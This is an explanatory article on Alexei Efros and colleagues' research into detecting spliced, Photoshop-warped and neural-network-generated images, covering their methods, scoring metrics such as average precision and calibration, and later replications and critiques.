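# Alexei Efros's work on detecting synthetic and manipulated images

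## Who Efros is and how fake-image detectors are scored

Alexei Efros is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He works on computer vision, which is getting computers to interpret images, and computer graphics, which is using computers to make them. His best-known methods fill holes in photographs, turn sketches into pictures and repaint horses as zebras. He has also worked on telling fake images from real ones. With Sheng-Yu Wang, Oliver Wang, Richard Zhang and Andrew Owens, he built one detector for faces warped in Photoshop (2019) and another for images made by neural networks (2020).

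Efros grew up in St. Petersburg and came to the United States at 14. He earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2003, taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 2004 and returned to Berkeley in 2013. As a graduate student he developed a way to fill holes in photographs, for instance by replacing a dumpster in a redwood forest with plausible trees. Adobe later adopted a version of it for Photoshop's "content-aware fill" tool, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Computing Pioneer Helping AI See*. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2017) gave him its 2016 Prize in Computing for "groundbreaking data-driven approaches" to graphics and vision. ACM SIGGRAPH, the association's graphics group, gave him its *Computer Graphics Achievement Award* in 2026.

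Efros takes the same "data-driven" view of his work. In *All The Pretty Pictures*, a Communications of the ACM interview after the 2016 prize, he said he had had "just one idea" in his career, that researchers prize algorithms and forget how much of the world's complexity is in the data. One of his early projects gave poor results with 20,000 photographs from the web. His student James Hays suggested that they keep downloading, and they ended up using two million for the paper. The later detectors reflect the same view, since their networks are fairly ordinary and most of the thought went into the training images.

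### The generators

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes an image through layers of small filters. Each filter slides across the image and responds to a local pattern, such as an edge. Training sets the filters' values. A CNN can output a single number, such as the probability that a photo is fake, or a whole image.

Training a CNN to output pictures requires a formula that scores its attempts, and good formulas are hard to write. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, pointed out that if the formula simply measures the pixel-by-pixel distance to the right answer, the network tends to average all the plausible answers, and the result is a blur. A generative adversarial network (GAN) gets round this by using a second network as the judge. The generator G makes images, and the discriminator D tries to tell them from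 real ones. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the two to a counterfeiter and the police. In symbols, with y a real image and z the random noise from which the generator starts, training seeks

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_y[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where D(y) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that y is real. The discriminator is a fake-image detector in its own right, and the generator improves by learning to get past it.

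Efros co-wrote two of the best-known GAN papers. Pix2pix, by Isola and colleagues, translates one kind of image into another, such as an outline drawing into a photo. It learns from matched pairs, and its discriminator receives the input along with the output, so it can reject a realistic image that doesn't match the input. Matched pairs are often expensive to collect, and for some tasks, such as turning a photo of a horse into one of a zebra, they cannot exist. Zhu, Park and colleagues therefore built CycleGAN, described in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), which needs only a set of horse pictures and a separate set of zebra pictures. It trains one generator for each direction and penalizes any difference between the original image and the same image after it has been translated and then translated back. Without that penalty, a generator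 could satisfy the discriminator with any realistic zebra, even one unrelated to the input horse.

CycleGAN later turned up on the other side of Efros's work. It was one of the 11 generators on which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, tested their detector. (The paper went online in 2019 and appeared at a conference in 2020, hence "the 2020 detector"; later papers often call it CNNSpot.)

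Diffusion models, the type behind Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, came slightly too late for that test. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, wrote that to their knowledge nobody had yet shown such a model making high-quality images, and then did so. Their method has a fixed half and a learned half. The fixed half adds a little random noise to a training image, over and over, until nothing of the picture remains; Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. The noisy image at step t is

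$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the original, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the steps go on. A network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network step by step, removing some of the predicted noise each time. No discriminator takes part. That is one reason to doubt in advance that a detector raised on GAN images would recognize a diffusion model's output.

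### Splice detection without fakes

Before either of the two detectors, Efros worked on detecting splices, an older kind of forgery in which someone pastes part of one photo into another. In *Fighting Fake News* (2018), Huh, Liu and colleagues, including Efros, presented a method that trains only on real photographs. They argued that people can manipulate images in too many ways for any collection of splices to suffice as training data.

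The method relies on EXIF metadata, the tags a camera writes into each file, such as lens make, focal length and JPEG settings. The two parts of a splice usually come from different cameras or were processed differently, which may leave traces in the pixels. A forged file won't have accurate tags for both parts, so the method uses the tags only as training labels.

The network takes two patches of 128 by 128 pixels and estimates, for each of 80 EXIF attributes, the probability that both patches have the same value. Huh and colleagues trained it on patches from 400,000 Flickr photos. They also blurred, resized or recompressed some patches and had the network predict whether both had received the same treatment, which brought the number of predictions to 83. A small second network combines these predictions into one probability that the two patches come from the same photo. For a suspect image,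 the program compares up to 625 patches and maps the region that is inconsistent with the rest.

Surprisingly, the easiest attribute to predict was a free-text field for user comments. Some camera makers and photo apps fill it in automatically ("Processed with VSCOcam"), so it shows how software has treated the picture. The network was evidently detecting traces of an image's whole history, including processing after it was taken.

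Huh and colleagues scored detection by mean average precision, which measures how reliably a method ranks manipulated images above authentic ones; 1.0 is perfect. Their method reached 0.98 on Columbia, a set of 180 fairly simple splices, and 0.87 on the harder Carvalho set. At locating the splice, it scored 0.91 on Columbia and 0.51 on Carvalho, against 0.60 and 0.18 for a network trained on actual splices. They also gathered 201 fakes from The Onion, a parody news site, and from a Reddit forum for Photoshop jokes. On these, their method scored 0.48 at localization and the trained network scored 0.25, so even the better method was far from reliable on pictures made by many different people.

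The method did badly on a third set, Realistic Tampering, scoring 0.55 for detection, though no method in the comparison exceeded 0.58. Many of the set's splices are small enough to fall between the sampled patches. Others copy one part of a photo to another part of the same photo, so the metadata match. Plain bright skies also caused false alarms. A wholly synthetic image poses a more basic difficulty, since it has no second source whose patches could be inconsistent with the rest. Huh and colleagues also warned that a truly general method would have to deal with forgers who adapt to it.

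### The 2019 panel

Efros discussed that warning publicly on April 18, 2019, at a TechCrunch conference on robotics and AI in Berkeley's Zellerbach Hall. The date and place come from *Berkeley Robotics highlighted at TechCrunch event*, by CITRIS, which co-sponsored the day. He shared a panel with Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher then at Dartmouth College. The science writer Melissa Pandika gives the fullest account in *DeepFake News*. Efros said that faked photographs are nearly as old as photography, but that "any kid with a computer" could now make them, not just dictators, spy agencies and effects studios. He expected forgers to adapt to every improvement in detection. "You are fighting, but you're never going to win," he said, and later, "I think the fake news will always be a slight bit ahead."

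Efros did not conclude that detection was pointless. He said that Google and Facebook had asked him for help, and pointed to MediFor, a US defense research program on authenticating images and video that helped fund both the splice paper and the 2020 detector. He also wanted legislation to restrict how people use the technology. Farid agreed that forensic researchers would lose the race against forgers, but thought the work worthwhile because each round would leave fewer people able to make a convincing fake. By that standard, a detector can be useful without catching every fake. Farid also noted that forgers can study published detectors, which raises the question of whether to publish them at all.

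### Fingerprints and generalization

Most detectors of generated images look for a fingerprint, a faint and usually invisible statistical pattern that a generator leaves in its output. The term comes from camera forensics, where tiny manufacturing flaws in a sensor mark every photo it takes. In *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018) asked whether GANs leave similar marks, starting with CycleGAN and ProGAN. ProGAN later supplied the 2020 detector's training images.

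They run a denoising filter f over an image X to estimate the picture content, then subtract that estimate from X to get a residual R = X − f(X). If the generator adds the same pattern F, its fingerprint, to every image, each residual equals F plus random noise W. Averaging enough residuals cancels the noise and leaves F. With 512 images from each GAN, the averages formed stable, nearly periodic patterns. The residuals of new images correlated with their own generator's fingerprint and hardly at all with the other's.

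Distinct fingerprints help identify which generator made an image, but they make it harder to build a detector that works on all generators. Marra and colleagues cited earlier evidence that a detector trained on one GAN does much worse on another. Their early results also suggested that the same GAN leaves a different fingerprint when trained on different pictures, although fingerprints from one architecture weakly resembled each other. Generalization is a detector's success on generators or editing tools absent from its training data, and it depends on how much their fingerprints have in common. Efros described the same problem in self-driving to Quanta, using the example of a car that is trained in California and first encounters snow when tested in Minnesota.

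### From score to verdict

A detector usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that an image is fake. An image that scores above a cut-off, conventionally 0.5, is classified as fake. Accuracy is the share of images classified correctly. Suppose a detector scores two real photos and two fakes as follows.

| Image | Score | Verdict at cut-off 0.5 | Verdict at cut-off 0.1 |
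|---|---|---|---|
| Real photo A | 0.01 | real (right) | real (right) |
| Real photo B | 0.02 | real (right) | real (right) |
| Fake C | 0.20 | real (wrong) | fake (right) |
| Fake D | 0.30 | real (wrong) | fake (right) |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector labels every image real, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. Yet both fakes score well above both photos. Average precision (AP) measures how well the scores rank fakes above photos. To calculate it, we go down the list from the highest score, find the share of images so far that are fake each time we reach a fake, and average those shares. Here the share is 1 out of 1 at D and 2 out of 2 at C, so AP is 100%. With many images, AP becomes the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is how *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) defines it. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 raises the accuracy to 100% as well, with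 no change to the detector.

Moving the cut-off in this way is called calibration. It can correct a badly placed cut-off, but not a ranking that puts a real photo above a fake. If photo B scored 0.25 instead, between the two fakes, the shares would be 1 out of 1 and 2 out of 3, so AP would fall to 83%, and no cut-off would get more than three of the four images right.

Misplaced boundaries usually cause detectors to pass fakes as real. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, found that detectors tend to make this error on images from unfamiliar generators. They illustrate it with the 2020 detector, tested on images from newer generators including the commercial service Midjourney. They suspect that a detector learns to look for the particular flaws in its training fakes and treats images without them as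 real. To correct this, they add the same constant to every image's logit, the logarithm of the odds that the image is fake. In the table, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 is equivalent to multiplying every image's odds by nine. That raises the fakes' scores to 0.69 and 0.79 but the photos' only to 0.08 and 0.16, so a cut-off of 0.5 works again.

A single constant is enough only if the new generator shifts the evidence by about the same amount for all its fakes. Yang and colleagues assume that it does, reasoning that each generator's images deviate in a consistent way, but this may not hold for a new generator.

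A user with one suspicious picture needs a verdict on it, but AP only measures how well a detector ranks many images. A detector with a high AP can still have much lower accuracy. On images from the generator StyleGAN, Wang and colleagues reported an AP of 99.6%, but an accuracy of 87.1% with the cut-off from training and 96.8% with the best possible one. That best cut-off was chosen using the labelled test images, so the higher figure is an upper limit. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) is stricter and fixes the cut-off on separate images before testing on new generators. It also notes that the right cut-off depends on the consequences of a mistake. A newsroom may accept false alarms so that fewer fakes get through, while someone judging whether a person made an artwork has good reason to set the cut-off much higher.

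## Detecting Photoshopped faces

In 2019, most press coverage of fake pictures concerned deepfakes, in which a neural network swaps or animates a real person's face. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Detecting Photoshopped Faces by Scripting Photoshop* that ordinary editing software was the bigger source of manipulated images. They wrote that neural fakes still had visible flaws, unlike skilled Photoshop edits. They cited a textbook by Farid for this and gave no count of their own. They studied warping, in which an editor stretches or squeezes parts of a face, for example to slim a jaw or turn a frown into a smile. A warped photo contains nothing from any other photo, so a splice detector has no mismatch to find.

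The idea came from a conversation between Richard Zhang and Oliver Wang at Adobe, according to Kunz (2020) in *Advancing the Science of Image Forensics*. They were looking at Photoshop's Face-Aware Liquify tool for another project and wondered whether it left a detectable signal. Efros had been Zhang's doctoral adviser, and by 2020 he was also consulting for Adobe. Sheng-Yu Wang, the paper's first author, was an undergraduate at Berkeley. Zhang told Kunz that they "weren't sure this was even possible", since a slightly warped face still looks natural.

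### Making fakes with Photoshop itself

Training a network takes many labelled examples, but nobody had a large collection of hand-made Photoshop fakes, and commissioning one was impractical. The artist whom Wang and colleagues later hired to make test images averaged 7.8 minutes per image. At that rate, their training fakes would have taken about 12 years of nonstop work.

Wang and colleagues used a script to generate the fakes in Photoshop. Its Face-Aware Liquify tool locates the features of a face and fits a mesh over them. The tool has 16 parameters, such as nose width, eye distance and chin height, and changing one moves the points of the mesh and the pixels with them. Wang and colleagues collected real faces from Flickr portraits and from Open Images, a public set of Flickr photos. For each face, the script set the 16 parameters at random and saved the result, six times over. Every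 fake therefore came with its original and a correct label, without any labeling by hand.

The published totals for the training set differ. The first version of the paper gives 1.295 million images in the text and 1.1 million in a table. The supplement to the conference version, *Detecting Photoshopped Faces by Scripting Photoshop Supplemental Material* (2019), lists 185,000 collected faces, but only 135,400 originals and 812,400 warped copies for training the classifier, or about 948,000 images. All three totals are consistent with six warped copies per face, so the difference is in the number of faces counted.

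Wang and colleagues acknowledged that random parameters are an odd substitute for an artist's choices, but they hoped random sampling would cover the realistic edits along with many unrealistic ones. They also warned that Flickr's users are mostly Western and post better photographs than most people do.

### Two networks

One CNN, the global classifier, takes a face and outputs the probability that someone has warped it. Wang and colleagues trained it at two resolutions, with the photo's shorter side resized to 400 or 700 pixels. They also augmented the training images, randomly varying the JPEG compression, resizing method, brightness, contrast and saturation so that the network would learn to cope with such changes.

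The other CNN predicts how far and in which direction each pixel moved. To get correct answers for training, Wang and colleagues ran an existing motion-estimation program on each original and its warped copy, and ignored pixels where the estimate was inconsistent. Training the network to output exact distances from the start worked poorly, so they first trained it to sort each pixel's movement into one of 121 classes, covering whole-pixel shifts of up to five pixels along each axis, and then fine-tuned it to give exact values.

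The training minimizes a weighted sum of three errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = 1.5\,\mathcal{L}_{epe} + 15\,\mathcal{L}_{ms} + \mathcal{L}_{rec}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{epe}$, the endpoint error, is the distance between the predicted and the true movement, averaged over the pixels.
- $\mathcal{L}_{ms}$ compares how the predicted and the true movement change across the face, at spacings from 2 to 64 pixels. It keeps the predicted map smooth where the real warp was smooth.
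- $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ is the reconstruction error. The program moves every pixel back by the predicted amount and measures how far the result differs from the original photo.

The reconstruction error is closest to what a user wants, but it isn't enough on its own. On an evenly lit cheek, many different movements give almost the same picture, so the error hardly distinguishes between them, and the unwarped image has artifacts. In the first version of the paper, adding it to the others raised the average improvement on an artist's edits from 2.17 to 2.55 decibels, a unit explained below.

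The team told fxguide, a visual effects site, that they had trained the undo network only on warped faces because the task was so hard. The network was therefore never trained to leave untouched faces unchanged, so its output is of little use unless the classifier has already flagged the photo.

### People, scripted edits and an artist

Wang and colleagues tested whether people could spot the scripted warps through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Forty participants saw a real face and its warped copy side by side for six seconds and picked the one they thought was warped. After 15 practice pairs, each judged 35 more. They were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

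The high-resolution classifier reached 97.1% accuracy on scripted edits. It classified each photo on its own, which is harder than comparing the original and edited versions.

The artist's edits are a better guide to real use than the random warps. Wang and colleagues had a professional alter 50 photographs with Face-Aware Liquify, half to make the person more attractive and half to change the expression. These edits were easier to see than the random warps, and people picked the altered photo in 71.1% of pairs. The detector picked it in 49 of the 50 pairs (98.0%), and its accuracy on single photos was 90.0%. Training on random warps therefore carried over to deliberate ones, although one artist and 50 photographs are a small sample.

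Wang and colleagues could only partly undo the artist's edits. Unwarping the photos brought them closer to the originals by an average of about 2.2 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of how closely two images match. That corresponds to removing roughly 40% of the squared pixel error. In Adobe Research's launch announcement, *Image Forensics* (2019), Zhang said that a "magic universal 'undo' button" for image edits was "still far from reality".

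The 2018 splice detector scored close to chance on the scripted warps, as did FaceForensics++, a network trained on face swaps and on faces animated by another person's expressions. The 2020 detector would also fail on these edits. The first version of the warp classifier had some success with other fakes, with an AP of 70.9% on deepfakes and 64.7% on face swaps, but its AP was 49.0% on Face2Face, a method that transfers one person's expressions to another.

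Press reports overstated the results. Digital Synopsis, a design site, wrote that the AI had correctly detected 99.4% of manipulated images, against 53.5% for people. The 99.4% is the low-resolution model's score on the paired task in the first version of the paper. It can fairly be compared with the human figure, but it isn't the share of fakes the model caught, which was 93.9% when the same model judged photos one at a time. The Register's *Finally, an AI that can reliably catch and undo Photoshop airbrushing* reported that the network restored photos with "98.9 per cent precision". That number is the classifier's AP, which doesn't measure restoration. The headline was also wrong, because the training images contained no airbrushing, and Wang and colleagues say on their project page that airbrushing can make detection very hard.

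### What the classifier picks up

At the launch, Efros said that the task "might sound impossible" because faces vary so much. He thought it worked because a deep network can combine low-level image data, such as the artifacts of warping, with "higher level cues such as layout". When Photoshop stretches a patch of skin, for example, it calculates new pixels from their neighbors, which changes the fine texture. Zhang told Kunz that the network might also use the regular block pattern that JPEG compression leaves in a photo, which warping bends, but he added that "you don't know exactly how they solved the problem".

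In the supplement, Wang and colleagues describe testing the classifier on images without a portrait, including random noise, and on random warps from a different program, X2face.

| Images | Source of warp | Accuracy | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Face-Aware Liquify | 93.7% | 98.9% |
| Faces | X2face | 64.7% | 74.0% |
| Photos other than portraits | Face-Aware Liquify | 67.7% | 77.3% |
| Random noise | Face-Aware Liquify | 44.5% | 92.9% |
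| Random noise | X2face | 36.5% | 82.0% |

Wang and colleagues tested their face-trained classifier on noise images, which contain no facial features. It ranked warped noise above plain noise with an average precision of 92.9%, so it must have been responding to low-level traces. Its accuracy was below 50%, however, because the cut-off from training was badly placed for noise. When they trained a classifier on warped noise alone, it labelled only 49.6% of face images correctly. They concluded that low-level cues play a part but are not sufficient.

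The second half of that conclusion is less well supported than the first. Photographs have low-level traces that noise may lack, such as the JPEG blocks, and a network trained on noise would not have learned to use them. That network's failure on faces fits Efros's account, but it would also fit a detector that used only low-level traces.

### Facebook, paper and a different brush

Fine traces are easy to destroy. When Wang and colleagues uploaded the artist's edits to Facebook, which processes photos, the high-resolution model's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 55.0%, which is indistinguishable from guessing on a test set of about 100 images. The low-resolution model trained with augmentation did better, at 67.0%.

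The ranking of the two models reverses after an upload. The 700-pixel model does better on clean files because it has more fine detail to work with, but uploading removes much of that detail. The 400-pixel model relies on coarser evidence, more of which survives. Augmentation involves a similar trade-off. In the first version of the paper, leaving it out of the low-resolution model raised AP on scripted edits slightly, from 98.9% to 99.4%, but lowered AP on the artist's edits from 94.7% to 84.6%. Since people mostly see doctored portraits after a website has resized and compressed them, the Facebook figures are probably a better guide to everyday use than the 97.1%.

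To imitate checking a magazine cover, Wang and colleagues printed 30 photos from each of their two sources on an office copier and scanned them back in. This also lowered accuracy, from 94.2% to 69.2%, with a standard error of 6 points. Heavy blurring reduced accuracy to chance. The team told fxguide that blur and compression hurt performance but "not all the way down to uselessness", which is true only of moderate damage.

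The detector also did poorly on a further set of edits that the artist made with Photoshop's general Liquify tool, which pushes pixels around freehand and can be used on hair or bodies as well as faces. Accuracy was 64.0% and AP 85.6%. The gap suggests that the cut-off was again part of the problem and that calibration would recover some of the lost accuracy. Calibration would not help the undo network. In the first version of the paper, unwarping these edits left the photos 0.61 dB further from the originals than doing nothing would have.

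### After 2019

Zhang demonstrated the detector at Adobe's MAX conference in November 2019 as "Project About Face", one of the experimental tools in Adobe Research's *From Animation to Audio to Augmented Reality* (2019). He tried the undo function live, and DIYPhotography's *Adobe's new AI feature can detect image manipulations and undo them* noted that it worked less well on the ears.

Wang and colleagues released the code, the trained networks and 2,000 test images, but licensing prevented them from releasing the training set. For *Doctored or Not*, two Stanford students, Anand and Cao, obtained the warping script from them and ran it on 52,000 faces from another collection to build their own dataset. Their network, a standard design, reached 94.3% accuracy on new scripted warps. It shared the original's main weakness, with accuracy falling to 84% on gentler warps and 63% on a set of faces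 that experts had doctored by patching as well as warping.

Later researchers extended this approach to more kinds of edit. Wang and colleagues had left skin smoothing for future work. Ying, Xu and colleagues (2023) covered it in *RetouchingFFHQ*, along with skin whitening, face lifting and eye enlargement. They used commercial retouching services from Megvii, Tencent and Alibaba to produce 652,568 retouched images from 58,158 faces, each labelled with the type and strength of every edit. They argued that a yes-or-no verdict fails to separate harmless touch-ups from serious deception. They also found that the same edit looks different from one service to another, so they recommended testing a detector on services that were not used to make its training data.

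Undoing the edits has become its own research topic. *Face2Face* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) restores a face using a label that names the retouching. In *MoFRR*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) claim to be the first to consider restoring retouched faces, but Zhao's system and the 2019 undo network came earlier. *MoFRR* first predicts which of the four edits were made to a photo. It then runs a separate diffusion model for each predicted edit, plus a general one, and merges the results.

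A diffusion model can repair changes that moving pixels cannot reverse, such as skin texture that a smoothing filter has erased. But the new pixels it generates may show a plausible but wrong face. Liu and colleagues had courtroom evidence in mind, so they score a restored face on how closely it matches the original photo, both pixel by pixel and according to face-recognition software, and not on how realistic it looks.

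## Detecting images made by neural networks

The warp detector had to recognize the traces of one tool. Someone checking a picture found online usually doesn't know what made it, and most evidence before 2020 suggested that a detector of generated images would fail in that situation. *ForensicTransfer* (2018) reports that a CNN trained on one kind of manipulation does poorly on others, even related ones. It proposes adapting the detector with a few examples of each new kind, which doesn't help when a generator is so new that nobody has collected any. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) describes a method that runs real photos through an imitation of a GAN's processing steps and trains a classifier on the resulting traces, so it needs no fakes for training. The classifier generalized well to GANs with a similar structure.

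In their 2020 paper, Wang and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on fakes from a single GAN and found that it could recognize the output of many other generators it had not been trained on. This required varied training images, some of them degraded at random. They took the result as a sign that the CNN generators of the time shared some systematic flaw.

### The recipe

All the training fakes came from ProGAN. Wang and colleagues used 20 copies, each trained on a different category of LSUN, a large collection of photos sorted by subject. Categories included airplanes, cats, sofas and potted plants. For each one, they took 18,000 fakes and 18,000 real photos, for a total of 720,000 images. They prepared the real photos the same way as the ones ProGAN had been trained on, so that the classifier couldn't separate real from fake by differences in cropping or resizing.

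The classifier was ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN already trained to sort photos of everyday objects. Wang and colleagues trained it further on random crops of 224 by 224 pixels. For testing, they cropped the center of each image without resizing it, because resizing blends neighboring pixels and can erase the traces.

Before cropping a training image, the program sometimes blurred it by a random amount and sometimes saved it as a JPEG of random quality. In the heavier version of this augmentation, each change had a 50% chance, so about a quarter of the images received neither. In the lighter version, each had a 10% chance, and 81% of the images received neither. Augmentation is usually thought to help because a network trained only on unaltered images can rely on the finest details of ProGAN's fingerprint, which other generators may not share, but this is still a guess. When two researchers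 who rebuilt the detector asked about it, the paper's first author agreed that it was hard to say exactly why augmentation improves generalization.

### Eleven generators

To test the detector, Wang and colleagues assembled ForenSynths, a set of real images and images from 11 generators, six of which are GANs. CRN and IMLE learn by comparing their output with a target image, without a discriminator. SITD and SAN improve real photographs, so "fake" here means only that a neural network produced the pixels. The remaining images are face swaps taken from videos.

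The AP figures below come from the paper. The accuracies come from its appendix and are for the lighter version, with the cut-off left at 0.5.

| Generator | Output | AP, no augmentation | AP, heavier | AP, lighter | Accuracy, lighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN (training) | objects and scenes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| StyleGAN | objects and scenes | 96.3% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 87.1% |
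| BigGAN | objects | 72.2% | 88.2% | 84.5% | 70.2% |
| CycleGAN | translated photos | 84.0% | 96.8% | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| StarGAN | altered faces | 100.0% | 95.4% | 98.2% | 91.7% |
| GauGAN | scenes from label maps | 67.0% | 98.1% | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| CRN | scenes from label maps | 93.5% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 86.3% |
| IMLE | scenes from label maps | 90.3% | 99.5% | 98.4% | 86.2% |
| SITD | brightened dark photos | 96.2% | 92.7% | 97.2% | 90.3% |
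| SAN | enlarged photos | 93.6% | 63.9% | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| DeepFake | swapped faces | 98.2% | 66.3% | 89.0% | 53.5% |
| Mean | | 90.1% | 90.8% | 92.6% | 80.0% |

Even without augmentation, the detector generalized better than earlier work suggested it would. The heavier augmentation then raised AP from 72.2% to 88.2% on BigGAN and from 67.0% to 98.1% on GauGAN, but sharply lowered it on two others, from 93.6% to 63.9% on SAN and from 98.2% to 66.3% on DeepFake. SAN performs super-resolution, enlarging a photo and filling in plausible fine detail. Only that detail is synthetic, so a detector that has learned not to rely on fine detail has little evidence to use.

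These losses nearly cancel the gains, and the mean rises by less than a point. JPEG compression alone gave a mean of 93.0%, higher than either combination, while blur alone lowered it to 84.4%. The reason to use both is that pictures in circulation may have been blurred or compressed. The means are also slightly inflated because they include ProGAN itself. Without it, the heavier version averages 89.8% and the lighter one 91.9%.

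Variety in the training images made a clearer difference. With the heavier augmentation, mean AP was 81.3% when the detector trained on two categories, 87.9% with eight, 91.4% with 16 and 90.8% with all 20, so the benefit had leveled off. More categories also meant more images, so Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by training on a tenth of the data spread over all 20 categories. This detector reached 87.8%, compared with 81.3% for the one trained on two full categories. Both trained on 72,000 images, so the difference of 6.5 points comes from variety alone.

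The lighter version scored an AP of 99.1% on StyleGAN2, StyleGAN's successor, which came out too late to be one of the 11. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) later added a result for StyleGAN3, released in 2021, to the documentation for their code. The detector had an AUC of 92% on that model, meaning a randomly chosen fake scored higher than a randomly chosen photo 92% of the time.

### How easy is "easy"?

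AP measures ranking, and the accuracies in the last column of the table are considerably lower. The lighter version classified an average of 78.0% of images correctly across the ten unfamiliar generators, but did little better than chance on SAN and DeepFake. The heavier version did worse on several generators, with accuracies of 73.4% on StyleGAN, 68.4% on StyleGAN2 and 59.0% on BigGAN, even though its AP on StyleGAN2 was 98.0%. In their documentation, Wang and colleagues give the heavier version for checking a single image and note that its output is uncalibrated.

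"Easy to spot" therefore meant that a classifier with no special forensic design could usually rank fakes above photos, even when the fakes came from an unfamiliar generator, but not that it could reliably judge a single picture of unknown origin. Calibration partly solves this problem if the user has labelled images from the same generator. But as *Towards Universal GAN Image Detection* (2021) points out, the right cut-off varies widely from one GAN to another, and in real use nobody knows which GAN made the image.

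The most direct challenge to the word "easy" came from Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and three colleagues at the University of Naples, in *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?* (2021). They thought the existing literature gave an "overly optimistic view". They retrained seven detectors on the ProGAN images and tested them on other GANs. Besides accuracy, they measured how many fakes each detector caught when its cut-off was set to flag only 5% of real photos. At that cut-off, the 2020 detector caught 69.0% of StyleGAN2's low-resolution images and 45.2% of BigGAN's.

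The BigGAN figure is a problem for large-scale use. Suppose a website receives a million pictures, of which 10,000 are BigGAN fakes. The detector would flag about 4,500 of the fakes along with 49,500 real photos, so fewer than one in ten flagged pictures would be fake. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more fakes.

ResNet-50 shrinks the image in its first layers, which discards fine detail before most of the network can use it. Gragnaniello and colleagues also found that removing this early shrinking, while keeping the same training fakes, raised accuracy by about 15 points on average, and from 59.2% to 93.5% on BigGAN. Much of the 2020 detector's weakness therefore came from its off-the-shelf network, and training on one generator could work better than the original figures indicated.

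### A critique and a reproduction

Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020), in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about generalization. They tested the standard CNN Xception and the ForensicTransfer network, using only faces. They did not test the 2020 detector, which was unpublished when they ran their experiments. In their most realistic test, they trained both networks on fakes from three older generators and tested them on StyleGAN images.

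Xception had the best average accuracy, at 62.4%. It classified 99.9% of real photos correctly, but caught only 49.5% of StyleGAN faces modeled on celebrity photos and 0.1% of those modeled on Flickr portraits. In a survey with the Flickr-style faces, 496 people did better than the software, averaging 70.1%.

These results don't contradict the 2020 paper as much as they seem to. Hulzebosch and colleagues reported no AP, and a detector that labels nearly everything real may just have a badly placed cut-off. They also rescaled the images to fit each network, which can remove the evidence. Their training fakes were all faces, so they lacked the variety that had helped in the 2020 paper. Another of their tests shows how much variety might matter. When trained on StyleGAN's celebrity faces, Xception caught 99.6% of fakes of that kind but only 5.9% of StyleGAN's Flickr-style faces, although the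 generator's architecture was the same and only its training photos differed. Marra and colleagues had found that a GAN's fingerprint depends on its training photos, and training on 20 versions of ProGAN may teach a detector to ignore that part of the fingerprint.

Frank and Holz (2021), of Ruhr University Bochum, rebuilt the 2020 detector from scratch for *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They confirmed both main trends, that augmentation generally helped and that more categories did too. Their mean AP with the heavier augmentation was 93.8%, compared with 90.8% in the original.

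The higher figure came from a misreading. They had applied blur and JPEG compression together to half of the images, whereas the original program selects images for each separately. Correcting this lowered the mean to 91.4% and the AP on DeepFake from 93.7% to 73.0%. Repeated runs of the same program also gave different results on SITD, SAN and DeepFake, with SITD ranging from 84.8% to 90.7%, while results on the GANs were much steadier. The original figures for those three test sets are therefore only approximate, including the steep falls on SAN and DeepFake.

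Frank and Holz then tested how much the detector's performance depends on its architecture and training data. Replacing ResNet-50 with an older CNN, VGG-11, made almost no difference to the mean AP when both used the full augmentation. Without augmentation, adding categories brought no steady improvement, so more variety seems to help only when the images are also augmented. Replacing ProGAN as the source of training images had the largest effect. When they trained detectors without augmentation on two categories of StyleGAN2 images, the mean AP was 76.2%, against 86.4% for the same two categories from ProGAN. They suspected that ProGAN, as an older model, has more in common with the other generators in the test set. If so, results on ForenSynths overstate how well such a detector would work on newer generators, and the detector's users would have to keep updating its training images.

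### What the detector picks up

A GAN's generator usually starts from a small grid of numbers and enlarges it in stages. One common way to double the size is to insert a zero after every value and let a filter smooth over the gaps. In one dimension, if the original signal has the frequency spectrum X(f), the stretched signal has the spectrum

$$Y(f) = X(2f)$$

A sampled signal's spectrum repeats at intervals of one cycle per sample. Stretching the signal halves that interval, which puts an unwanted copy of the picture's coarse content among the high frequencies. The filter should remove that copy but rarely does so completely. The remainder forms a faint regular grid in the image and appears as bright dots or lines in the spectrum.

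Wang and colleagues looked for such marks by subtracting a blurred copy from each image and averaging the spectra of what was left. They found periodic patterns in most of the generated sets but not in the real photos. This supports the idea of a shared flaw, but it doesn't establish that the detector uses it. Images from ProGAN, the only generator the detector was trained on, showed relatively few of these patterns, as did images from BigGAN.

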